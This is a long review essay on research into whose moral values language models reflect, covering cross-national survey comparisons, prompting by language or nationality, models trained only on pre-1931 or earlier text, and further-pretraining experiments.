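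Education is harder to assess than nationality. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) scored each of the five WEIRD traits separately, using average years of schooling to measure education. Of the five models tested, GPT-3.5 matched WEIRD countries best, especially the Western and democratic ones, and BLOOM, a model built to be multilingual, matched them worst. These scores still compare countries, and a model could resemble countries with a lot of schooling without resembling the better-educated people within any of them.

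To find out which people within a country a model most resembles, researchers have to compare its answers with those of different groups there, as Santurkar and colleagues did for the United States in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a review of such tests, describes a study in which ChatGPT reproduced survey answers well for rich English-speaking countries and poorly for the Global South. The study also found biases by gender, education and social class.

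Durmus and colleagues (2023) widened the range of questions by combining the World Values Survey with international polls by the Pew Research Center. They too found that models' answers resembled those of the United States and other Western countries, and *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) lists this among the literature's recurring findings. Tao and colleagues (2024) placed five GPT models on a map of the world's cultures, with one axis running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the prompt named a nationality, the later models moved closer to that country's population for 71–81% of countries, but *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the Western default did not disappear.

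The map is based on only ten survey questions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which rebuilt the map, lists happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions and the importance of God among the ten. A model's place on the map therefore depends only partly on what it calls right and wrong.

### Chinese and American developers

Nearly all of this evidence concerned models from American companies. Chinese companies now make some of the best models that anyone can download, and the Chinese government requires models made in the country to embed socialist values. An earlier comparison by Liu and colleagues (2024) found individualist values in the output of two American models and collectivist values in that of two Chinese models. But its human sample was 30 Chinese university students, whom the researchers treated as a stand-in for Westerners.

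Haslett and colleagues tested ten American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Llama, and ten Chinese models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen, Ernie and Kimi. They compared the models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people, and the models' answers to the nineteen World Values Survey questions with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. They asked every question in English and in Chinese, and in each language they told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or didn't mention nationality. They ran each of these six conditions twenty times.

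Every model the researchers could score answered more like the American respondents than the Chinese ones on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey, when the models were assigned no nationality and each person's answers were compared with the model's answers in that person's language, similarity to an American was on average 0.30 higher than similarity to a Chinese person. The developer's country changed that gap by 0.03. Given how the researchers coded their regression, the gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the overall gap was about 0.18, and the developer's country made no detectable difference.

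The main result for the World Values Survey covers fifteen models, because the other five refused to answer some items, such as whether abortion is justifiable, in all twenty runs. The measure cannot count these refusals, although refusing is itself a kind of moral behaviour.

On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, perhaps because Americans' answers are more alike. A respondent can therefore appear "more American" on this questionnaire without having learned anything from Americans. Haslett and colleagues found that the lean towards Americans was much larger in each of the twenty models than in the average Chinese answers. Their finding still holds, but the World Values Survey separates the two populations better and deserves more weight.

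To see which items produced the gap, the researchers removed them in turn and recalculated the similarities. On the World Values Survey, the items that contributed most were homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming government benefits without entitlement. The models and the Americans rated the first two as more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and the last two as less justifiable. Removing the question on homosexuality had the largest effect, but it narrowed the gap by only about a tenth. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. On the other questionnaire, removing the items about care narrowed the gap by about a third. The Americans and the models gave those items their highest ratings, while the Chinese participants rated them about average.

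Switching to Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, had a small effect. On the World Values Survey, a person's similarity to a model was 0.042 higher when the prompt was in that person's language and 0.038 higher when the model was assigned that person's nationality. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the figures were 0.017 and 0.014. A switch from English to Chinese brings the model closer to Chinese people and takes it further from Americans, so the gap between the two groups' similarity to the model shrinks by about twice these amounts. For language on the World Values Survey, the reduction is about 0.08, which is more than the developer's country accounted for but leaves most of the gap.

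### Changing the language or the assigned nationality

Other researchers report that language and nationality matter a good deal. The findings disagree partly because the studies measured different things. A model's answer can change a lot when the question is asked in another language without getting closer to the answers of the people who speak that language.

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, in seven languages and for thirteen countries. They compared each answer with the full distribution of people's answers. For most questions they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. On their scale, 0 is a perfect match and 1 is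 the greatest possible distance. At baseline, the models' ordinary English answers were between 0.31 and 0.37 from those of the populations.

The next table gives the range across the four models. A positive number in the last column means the model's answers were closer to the matching population's than its English answers were.

| What the prompt contained | How far answers moved | Movement towards the matching population |
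|---|---|---|
| The question in the local language | 0.105 to 0.137 | −0.034 to 0.012 |
| "I am from" the country | 0.150 to 0.169 | −0.007 to 0.038 |
| An instruction to answer as if from the country | 0.192 to 0.216 | 0.019 to 0.059 |
| A question about how someone from the country would answer | 0.209 to 0.261 | 0.019 to 0.075 |

Translating the question changed the answers, but three of the four models moved slightly in the wrong direction. Asking the model to predict another person's answer worked best for every model except Claude, which did no better at this than when role-playing that person. Predictions improved most on religion and were often poor on democracy and trust in institutions.

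Predicting other people's moral verdicts is different from giving one. "Most people in Jordan would say that this is wrong" can be true whether or not the practice is wrong, and a model can generate that sentence while rating the practice acceptable in its own answer. The prediction results show that the corpora of these models contain a fair amount of information about other people's moral views. Prompts can elicit that information, but it doesn't determine the default answer.

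Wedgwood and colleagues also tried three smaller models built for Arabic, Russian and Hindi. None predicted its own region's answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini did, and asking the Arabic model for predictions moved its answers away from those of the Arab populations on average. These scores measure improvement over each model's own English answers. A model that already answered like the local population would have little room to improve, so the scores alone don't show how closely its English answers matched that population's.

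Results are similar for concrete dilemmas. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked thirteen openly available models whether actions were permissible, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. In one of their datasets, native speakers of each language had supplied the judgments for that language. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with those speakers was 0.75 in English, between 0.57 and 0.63 in Spanish, Chinese and Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If using Hindi brought out the moral views of Hindi speakers, agreement should have been about as high in Hindi as in English. On another dataset, of dilemmas from China with Chinese people's judgments, the models matched those judgments best when the dilemmas were in Russian.

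Poor understanding of Hindi could explain some of this, since a model that misunderstands a dilemma is unlikely to agree with people's answers to it. But the models' reasons also varied less across languages than one would expect if each language brought its own morality. Farid and colleagues studied the explanations that their strongest model, Qwen-3.5-27B, gave for its answers. It reasoned most often about consequences in five of the six languages, and about duties in Hindi.

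Asking a question in a country's language can also move a model's answers closer to what is published there, which may differ from what its people think. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes an investigation by The Economist at length, describes work by Hannah Waight and colleagues on politically charged questions in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. Models learn from published text, while surveys sample people, many of whom never publish anything. Where a state controls the press, a model's answers could therefore follow the local text closely and still match the local population poorly.

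The studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. Haslett and colleagues found that models' answers resemble Americans' more than other people's even when the language or identity is changed. Wedgwood and colleagues tested whether such changes move each answer closer to the distribution of answers in a given country, and the result depended on the wording of the request. Farid and colleagues measured agreement about particular acts, which depends on both skill in the language and moral outlook. All three found that prompting a model in a language does not reliably make it answer like that language's speakers.

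### Whether the gap grows as models improve

In one respect, language models seem to reflect humanity less well as they become more capable. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong the behavior was in 116 short scenarios, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). The scenarios included a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam and an employee joking with competitors about how badly the company did last year. A nationally representative sample of Americans had rated the same scenarios for a study published in 2015.

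The models ranked the types of wrongdoing roughly as Americans did. On average, though, they judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty more severely than the Americans, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity less severely. The widest gap was over loyalty. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models differed more from the average American, giving more weight to care, fairness and liberty and less to loyalty and authority.

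This fits with Haslett and colleagues' finding, since a model can be much closer to Americans than to Chinese people while drifting away from the average American. Moral psychologists have found that American liberals put more weight on care and fairness relative to loyalty, authority and purity than conservatives do, so the drift is towards one side of an American disagreement. The Economist's 2026 test of 25 leading models points the same way. According to Why Evolution Is True, most models' answers were more secular and placed more value on self-expression than even those of the countries with the most similar values. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, whose answers were far more traditional on religion.

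Kirgis calls the results preliminary, and for most of the models each score is an average of only ten replies. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The human ratings are a decade old, so some of the apparent drift could come from changes in what Americans think. Still, the evidence counts against the idea that more capable models converge on the average human opinion.

Newer models do better on a different measure, estimating what people in each country think. For most models, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability of a sentence such as "In [country], divorce is always justifiable" with that of the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". It then correlates the differences with national survey averages. The paper reports correlations near zero or negative for many older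 or smaller models, and substantially higher ones for advanced models with more post-training, including GPT-4o.

Size alone didn't produce the improvement. On the World Values Survey, Gemma, with 9 billion parameters, reached a correlation of 0.44, while a version of Llama with 70 billion reached 0.04. The smallest version of GPT-2, a much older model with 117 million parameters, reached 0.21. The survey averages may also contain an error. Mohammadi and colleagues say they set missing answers to 0 before averaging, on a scale that starts at 1. If the averages include those zeros, countries where many people declined to answer will look more disapproving than they are.

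These trends are compatible. A model can learn more about what Egyptians or Swedes think about divorce while its own ratings move further from both groups' ratings. Similarly, an ethnographer can understand a people's views without sharing them.

### Answers that depend on the question

Survey methods assume that respondents have fairly stable views. This is roughly true of people, at least on familiar topics, but less certain for models. *Calibrated to Whom?* cites evidence from Röttger and colleagues (2024) that a model forced to pick an option may answer differently than when it can write freely, and that small changes to a prompt can change its choice. Forced choice also differs from ordinary use, since few people who ask a chatbot for moral advice tell it to reply with a single digit.

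The results also depend on the questionnaire. Nunes and colleagues (2024), whom Kirgis cites, gave models both the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the scenarios that Kirgis later used. The models' answers to the two were significantly inconsistent, although both tests are supposed to measure the same moral concerns. Farid and colleagues considered models' direct answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire too unreliable to include in their main analysis. Masoud and colleagues (2025) used a survey of work-related values instead and found that GPT-4 matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones.

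The Western skew is probably real despite this instability, because it has appeared in studies with different questions, models and measures, and random changes of wording would be unlikely to shift so many results in the same direction. The instability casts more doubt on small differences, such as the 0.03 for the developer's country, and on claims about how a model would answer a particular question.

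### From resemblance to cause

Even a stable resemblance between a model's answers and Americans' wouldn't prove that American text caused the resemblance. Atari and colleagues found that Uruguay and the United States were the countries closest to the GPT model they tested. Uruguay has about three and a half million people, most of whom write in Spanish, so they can't have supplied much of the training text. Uruguayans probably share many views with the people who did.

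The companies that make the leading models rarely disclose their training text, so researchers can only guess at the causes. Haslett and colleagues suggest several. About half the text on the web is in English, so Chinese and American developers may be training on much the same corpus. Some Chinese companies may also have trained on the outputs of American models, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek, in which case their models would have acquired the American models' values along with their skills. Post-training is another possible cause. Developers commonly train assistants to be harmless, and avoiding harm is close to the questionnaire's theme of care, which contributed most to the gap there.

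Kirgis's results could also reflect post-training, because models from the same company tended to cluster together, but Kirgis says the study can't show which part of training is responsible. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 responses back to training data and found that only about 3% of the wording matched exactly. The models were therefore not simply copying passages, though a model can learn an attitude from many sentences without repeating any of them.

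A third possibility is that a model's answer reflects evidence in its training text, rather than imitation of a particular culture or a developer's preferences. Suppose a model rates beating children as unjustifiable, as most Americans in these surveys do. It may have picked up the attitude from American writers or from people who rated its answers. It may also have learned from evidence of the harm, as with the verdict on smoking in a car with children. All three explanations would produce the same number on the questionnaire and the same cosine.

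For the same reason, we can't infer from a resemblance which population is right. Researchers often call the skew a "bias", which is fair if the aim is to represent the world's people evenly. But if moral realism is true, even a worldwide majority can be wrong about a practice.

Zhou and colleagues checked their models' answers against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and charters from Asia, the Arab world and Africa. The models that resembled WEIRD countries less were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated a charter, especially on equality between men and women. Some agreed, for instance, that a husband should always know where his wife is. Other language models judged what counted as a violation, and human checks found those judgments to be 91% accurate, so the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the method. Governments' agreement on a charter also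 doesn't make its principles true. But the comparison measures the answers against a moral standard, which a comparison with any population's answers doesn't do.

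## Models trained only on texts from an earlier period

Questionnaires show whose opinions a finished model's answers resemble, but not how the same kind of model would have answered after training on other writers' text. Period models, language models trained from scratch only on text written before a set date, come much closer to showing this. If researchers do this training properly, every moral opinion the model picked up in pretraining was somebody's opinion before that date.

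Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 is far easier than training one only on older texts, but the modern model's parameters still reflect the later text in its corpus. Yakura and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2025) in which such instructions did not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bore on the question only indirectly. Later knowledge often bears on moral questions in this way. For example, the last ninety years of child psychology may well affect a modern model's answer to a question about spanking, even though the question doesn't mention that research.

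Replacing the whole corpus changes more than the thought experiment requires. Authors in 1930 held different moral views from authors today, but they also knew less medicine, used some words differently and wrote in different genres. The moral difference is also too small, because English and American authors in 1930 shared a language, a legal tradition and often a religion with many of the people who write on the web now. We can imagine a corpus whose moral views differ far more from today's.

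### How researchers build them

Levine and colleagues chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff for talkie-1930's training text because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. Nobody published digitally then, so all of the text comes from scans of paper, which software converted into characters. The software made many mistakes. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on these machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate, but it sometimes inserted modern facts into old pages, which would expose the model to knowledge from after 1930.

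*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library, and the rest includes parliamentary debates, scientific papers and transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. TypewriterLM is smaller than talkie, but its developers did more to keep modern influence out of post-training. Every example answer had to come from a document older than the cutoff. A program then discarded any answer containing a word that was neither in the source passage nor on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". The developers still used modern models to help choose which examples to keep, so modern influence could affect the selection but hardly the vocabulary.

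Other teams have built period models for other dates and languages. Göttlich and colleagues (2025) made Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three Polish models and warns that they reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, used Classical Chinese books from before the First Opium War as training text.

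| Model | Language | Parameters | Corpus | Intended cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | English | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | end of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | English | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | English | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | several, 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | Polish | 349 million | 3.1 billion words | 1918 |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | 1840 |

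### Later text that gets in

Levine and colleagues wrote a program to recognize documents whose wording is too modern for 1930 and removed the ones it flagged, but it missed some. An earlier version of talkie, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his New Deal laws. The 13-billion version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts get into the training text through documents catalogued under the wrong date and old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

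Liu's first attempt was much worse. The open collections of old Chinese books don't include publication dates, so Liu dated many books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. Liu therefore assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. The resulting corpus mostly ended at 1644 but included scattered twentieth-century material. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the most probable next character was the first character of the next reign's name. Liu then redated the books by a better method and trained a new model. A later check still found at least four books that seem to date from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

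Searching for modern words produces false alarms as well as misses. Kocur had to remove "Stalin" from the list of forbidden words because it appeared as a surname in newspapers from 1914. After training, Kocur checked the catalogue and found that late works from one of the two sources, including translations, made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the Polish corpus.

Researchers can also test the finished model. They give it descriptions of dated events and measure how improbable each description is under the model:

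bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) ÷ number of bytes in the description

A higher number means that the training text did less to prepare the model for that event. Levine and colleagues calculated this number for nearly 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature, and talkie's numbers rose after 1930, most steeply for the 1950s and 1960s. Luo and colleagues used 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and found a similar rise for period models near their cutoffs, but none for a modern model. These results are good evidence that the period models' training data excludes most later text, though an average over a decade can't reveal a few stray documents.

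Luo and colleagues also asked the models to explain particular events. The conversational version of talkie gave correct information about 53% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, or about nine events out of 1,025. The figures for TypewriterLM were at most about 21% before its cutoff and 0.6% after. These leaks are rare, but one of those they traced in TypewriterLM concerned the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the American law against racial discrimination. It came from a journal volume published long after 1913, which passed the filter because library catalogues sometimes date a journal by the year its series began.

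A document about the Civil Rights Act is likely to contain opinions about race as well as facts. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may also have entered their model, and that these would be hard to detect because someone would have to elicit particular answers and judge them. Leaked opinions can also be harder to date than leaked facts. If a 1950s introduction to a Victorian novel says that servants deserved better, a search for modern words won't find that remark.

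Later text that leaks in matters more on subjects that period writers rarely discussed. Many authors before 1931 wrote about capital punishment, so a few stray pages on it would make little difference. Very few would have discussed whether a school should employ an openly homosexual teacher, so a few later pages might supply most of the relevant text. Because later text tends to express later opinions, leaks should mostly make a period model's verdicts look more modern than they otherwise would.

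### Twelve unfinished sentences

Yakura and colleagues made the fullest moral comparison so far between a period model and a current one, giving talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5 the same unfinished sentences. They were mainly interested in their 240 British and American participants. After a session with talkie, participants lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.15 for those given GPT-5.5. Participants had to guess the model's verdicts in a game, so the researchers wanted acts that people disagree about.

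The researchers began with about 420 survey questions, including many that the polling organization Gallup first asked between 1935 and 1969. They drew a second pool from the General Social Survey, whose relevant questions start in 1972. That survey is too large to read through, so they ranked its questions by how much the share of people agreeing changed between the first and latest times each was asked. They kept the question with the largest change in each subject category, which gave them 44 questions.

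Some questions turned on things that a model from 1930 couldn't know about. Where they could, the researchers asked about the underlying practice instead, and otherwise they dropped the question. One about a Supreme Court decision of 1954, for example, became a question about teaching children of different races in the same schools. They also discarded questions of fact. One of these asked whether cigarettes cause lung cancer, and a change in the answers to that would record medical research instead of morality. Forty-one questions survived, from which they chose eight of Gallup's and four from the General Social Survey. The twelve acts were:

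- married women's paid work
- contraception
- the death penalty
- the physical discipline of children
- euthanasia
- abortion
- marriage between people of different races
- sex before marriage
- same-sex relations
- women in high political office
- requiring a police permit to buy a gun
- employing an openly homosexual teacher

Each question then became an unfinished sentence. For example, in 1936 Gallup asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if she had a husband capable of supporting her. The new version described a wife taking a paid job although her husband could support the household, and left the judgment blank. None of the sentences contains a moral word, so any praise or blame has to come from the model.

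For each sentence, Yakura and colleagues first asked the model for a one-word judgment, then put that word into the sentence and asked for a reason in a separate request. They drew 25 samples this way and picked one to represent the model, giving priority to the majority side. The sample also had to be coherent and easy for someone today to understand and guess. The reasons almost never repeated, so the one about differences of race being hostile to harmony in marriage is one of many that talkie generated, and the researchers chose it partly for its readability. Because talkie generated this reason after the verdict, we can't treat it as the verdict's cause.

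Two of talkie's other completions have been published, and both are clearly moral verdicts. In one, the death penalty for murder is "justifiable", because murder is "so dreadful that it cannot be too severely punished". In the other, striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse." The completion about interracial marriage is less clearly a moral verdict, because "unsuccessful" is a prediction about how such marriages turn out. Someone in 1930 who saw nothing wrong with them might have made the same prediction because they expected neighbours to be hostile.

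The models disagreed about ten of the twelve acts. Yakura and colleagues don't say which ten, so we can't be certain that the models disagreed about any particular act, including the three quoted here.

Participants who talked freely with talkie noticed that it endorsed equality in general terms but then judged particular groups in ways that seemed to contradict this. These observations were informal, but they suggest that counting disagreements about particular acts could exaggerate how much the models differ on general principles.

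### How much weight the count can bear

Talkie might be too weak a model to give meaningful verdicts. It is certainly much weaker than GPT-5.5. Luo and colleagues tested several models on picking the sensible ending to a description of an everyday activity. Talkie's base version got 49.8% right, about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with roughly an eighth as many parameters. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, got 65.9%. The test's modern English may account for some of this gap.

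Weakness alone doesn't explain the result, though. If each of talkie's verdicts had been a coin toss, we would expect about six disagreements in twelve, and ten or more would occur only about 2% of the time. A weak model might also condemn every act and so often disagree with a permissive one, but talkie approved of executions and spanking. The difference between the models is therefore probably systematic, and it could come from their corpora or their post-training.

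GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 draws, which suggests an effect of post-training, since developers often train assistants to be neutral on disputed questions. The researchers then restricted GPT-5.5 to two options, but they never restricted talkie this way. If the neutral answers were spread evenly over the twelve acts, GPT-5.5 would probably have taken the same side on most of them without the restriction. But if they were concentrated on four acts, they would make up almost every answer on those acts. GPT-5.5's default on those four would then be to take no side, and the restriction would have created the disagreement with talkie.

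The split draws on euthanasia and physical discipline were presumably talkie's, since GPT-5.5 tended to give the same word each time it judged an act. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the majority of 25 draws will be for the less likely answer about 15% of the time. Talkie's approval of spanking may therefore be only a slight preference, and another 25 draws could reverse the result. If both acts are among the ten disagreements, the draws were not split like this on the other eight.

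It is also unclear which version of talkie gave the verdicts. The developers' page for the model, talkie-lm's *talkie-1930-13b-base*, describes a base version, which has only been pretrained, and points to a separate version tuned to follow instructions. One appendix to *Time Machine Experiments* describes the system used in the experiment as instruction-tuned, but another describes the historical model as not instruction-tuned. Perhaps the tuned version talked with participants while the base version completed the sentences, but the published description doesn't settle it.

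If the verdicts came from talkie's base version, no modern model had rated its answers, but the comparison is between a model with no post-training and one with a great deal. If they came from the tuned version, modern models had influenced it in two ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rated its answers during training, and Levine and colleagues had finished by training it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Like the leaks, this influence is more likely to have pulled talkie's verdicts towards GPT-5.5's than away from them. In that case, the difference in corpora alone might have produced more than ten disagreements.

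### What authors printed and what people thought

To see whether talkie's verdicts resemble the opinions of its time, Yakura and colleagues compared the eight based on Gallup questions with the oldest poll result for each. Talkie matched the majority in five, but coin flips would produce at least that many matches 36% of the time. If abortion is excluded, because the 1962 poll asked about a specific case, talkie matched the majority in five of seven, and the chance of at least five matches from coin flips is 23%. Gallup's questions also began only in 1935, after talkie's cutoff, and the oldest result for some acts dates from decades after the cutoff. Where talkie and the poll differ, the public may have changed its mind in between.

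There is little evidence that talkie's verdicts match what most people thought in 1930. Yakura and colleagues regard the model as an extension of what people wrote and libraries preserved, and caution against treating it as a sample of the population. Contraception shows how far print and private opinion could differ. From 1873, American law banned mailing contraceptives or information about them, but American couples were having fewer children anyway.

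This gap between what was printed and what people believed hardly affects the question of corpus dependence, which concerns only the text the model learned from. It does affect what we can say about where the verdicts came from. Even if a model trained on the printed English of 1930 endorses spanking, we need other evidence to show that a model trained on the views of the whole population in 1930 would do the same.

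The printed text also contained plenty of disagreement. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of test questions about the period from 1831 to 1930, includes one on how important the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to Western education in India. A colonial commission of 1882 credited that education to his advocacy. Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, replied in 1922 that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. Talkie's corpus may well contain both views. When researchers reduce 25 draws to one verdict, they hide any trace a minority view left in the model's probabilities.

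### What the web-trained twin could settle

Talkie has a web-trained twin, which talkie-lm provides for controlled comparisons. The twin was trained on FineWeb, a large collection of modern web pages. It matches the base version of talkie in design and training computation, and neither model has been through post-training. If the two gave different moral verdicts, neither size nor training as an assistant could explain the difference.

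With the twin, we could divide the disagreement between talkie and GPT-5.5 into two parts. Let P be the probability that a model calls a given act wrong:

P(talkie) − P(GPT-5.5) = [P(talkie) − P(twin)] + [P(twin) − P(GPT-5.5)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing the corpus. The second covers everything else, including size, post-training and whatever GPT-5.5 learned from text the twin wasn't trained on. Suppose the probabilities for some act were 80% for talkie, 50% for the twin and 5% for GPT-5.5. Of the 75-point difference, 30 points would come from changing the corpus and 45 from everything else.

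If the twin's verdicts matched GPT-5.5's on most of the ten acts, the change of corpus would be enough to explain the disagreements. If they matched talkie's instead, GPT-5.5's verdicts would probably come more from post-training than from what people now write. The second outcome is plausible, since plenty of people on the web defend spanking and the death penalty.

Yakura and colleagues mention the twin as a way to make a closer comparison, but nobody appears to have published a study of its moral verdicts. In the closest work, Underwood and colleagues compare how well models reproduce the writing of the period. Each of their 866 questions has at least one real answer from a period text and several false ones, which are either factually wrong or in the wrong style for the date. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each version assigned the highest probability to a real answer.

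| Model | Filling gaps in passages | Writing to a given subject or form | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| talkie, tuned to follow instructions | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 |
| web-trained twin, base | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |

The base version of talkie beats its twin on all three kinds of question, by 21 points on filling gaps. That is about what one would expect if the corpus largely determines which sentences a model treats as likely. Some of the advantage may be memory, because talkie's developers and the makers of the test drew on the same digitized library collection, so talkie may have trained on some of the answers. On knowledge and inference, however, post-training lowered talkie's score by 19 points, nearly twice the difference made by changing the corpus. If post-training can shift answers about facts and reasoning that much, it could also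 account for a good part of a moral disagreement.

A moral comparison of the twins would have its own weaknesses. The scanned text is noisier than the web text and consists largely of books and newspapers, while the web text includes a lot of casual argument. There is also only one model of each kind. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained on the same corpus might give different answers to a close question, and researchers would need several training runs to know how often that happens.

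Liu's Chinese models show how to trace a difference to a particular part of the corpus. Liu trained three small models with the same design and number of training steps, but on corpora that ended at different dates. Adding later court records led the model to assign higher probability to descriptions of later events, and the effect began in the 1820s, when the added records begin. A similar series could test moral verdicts. If, across models with cutoffs ten years apart, the verdict on married women's work changed in the same decade as printed opinion, that would be much stronger evidence of corpus dependence than a single contrast between 1930 and 2026. The Ranke-4B family already has several cutoffs, although the latest, 1946, is too early for most of the shifts in opinion that the polls recorded.

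Even if the twins were perfectly matched, their verdicts could differ because they disagreed about morals or because they disagreed about facts. A model of 1930 might condemn contraception because the writers it learned from thought it sinful, or because some doctors of the time warned that it damaged women's health. Researchers could separate these explanations by stating in the question, for example, that a method is safe and reliable. If talkie still called its use wrong and the twin still didn't, the disagreement would more likely be moral. But talkie can misread even a short sentence, as it did the one about ending a pregnancy, so researchers would first have to check that it uses such information at all.

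## Experiments that change part of a model's training

Talkie and its web-trained twin differ in their entire corpus. Most experiments on training data change less. Researchers copy one trained model, train each copy a little further, and vary one part of that further training. If the copies then give different verdicts, the researchers can attribute the difference to the part they varied, provided the difference exceeds chance variation between training runs. The method is also cheap, since somebody else has already paid for the original pretraining.

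Researchers can change the text or survey answers a model is trained on, or its post-training. In further pretraining, the model keeps learning to predict the next word, but only in text the researchers have chosen, such as conservative newspapers. Fine-tuning on survey answers trains the model to answer a questionnaire as a particular population did, such as Nigerians. In post-training experiments, researchers turn the same base model into an assistant in two or more ways.

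None of these methods removes what the model has already learned. Corpus dependence concerns how a model trained only on conservative newspapers, for example, would differ from one trained only on the original corpus. Further pretraining instead compares two models that were both trained on the original corpus first, then one on conservative newspapers and the other on liberal ones. A small difference between them may only mean that the original corpus has more influence than the later training. These experiments can therefore establish corpus dependence more easily than they can rule it out.

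### Partisan news and past centuries

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the experiment in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected six corpora of similar size, made up of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news outlets and the discussion site Reddit, and used a classifier to remove hateful posts. They further trained two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus, then scored them on the political compass test, which has 62 statements such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers." RoBERTa fills in blanks and can't write replies, so the researchers left a gap in "I ... with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree". The test converts the answers into a social score and an economic score, each between −10 and 10.

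Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction. In one unusually large shift, left-leaning Reddit posts took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were small, though. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. Training for longer or on more text didn't drive the scores to the extremes. The test is also crude. Feng and colleagues acknowledge complaints that its statements are vague and its scoring is unclear, and much of it concerns economic policy.

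In another test, closer to moral judgment, they trained the copies of RoBERTa with different further pretraining to recognize hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. The copy that had learned from left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 out of 100 on hate speech against Black people, and its right-leaning counterpart scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning copy did better, scoring 86.9 to the left-leaning copy's 85.1. These differences are small, but they remained after identical later training.

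Moral views should differ more between centuries than between newspapers. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further trained copies of Llama 3, a modern open model, each on text from a single century between the 13th and the 21st. They used versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They then tuned every copy on the same 3,000 or so questions and answers, which GPT-4 had picked for being timeless and free of moral opinion. Asked how God and the king are related, the 13th-century model answered that God is the ultimate ruler and the king is accountable to him, while the 21st-century model answered that it depends on the culture and the religion.

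Qiu and colleagues asked the models 5,104 questions and summarized each model's answers in 19 numbers. Some questions were about worldviews, such as whether a discovery about the origin of the universe would be evidence of God's purpose. Others were about moral rules or moral foundations such as care and loyalty. The researchers then compared the models' values by calculating the cosine similarity between these sets of numbers. On worldviews, models of distant centuries were mostly less alike than models of neighbouring centuries. On moral foundations, all nine models were very similar. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic aspects of morality have been fairly stable throughout history.

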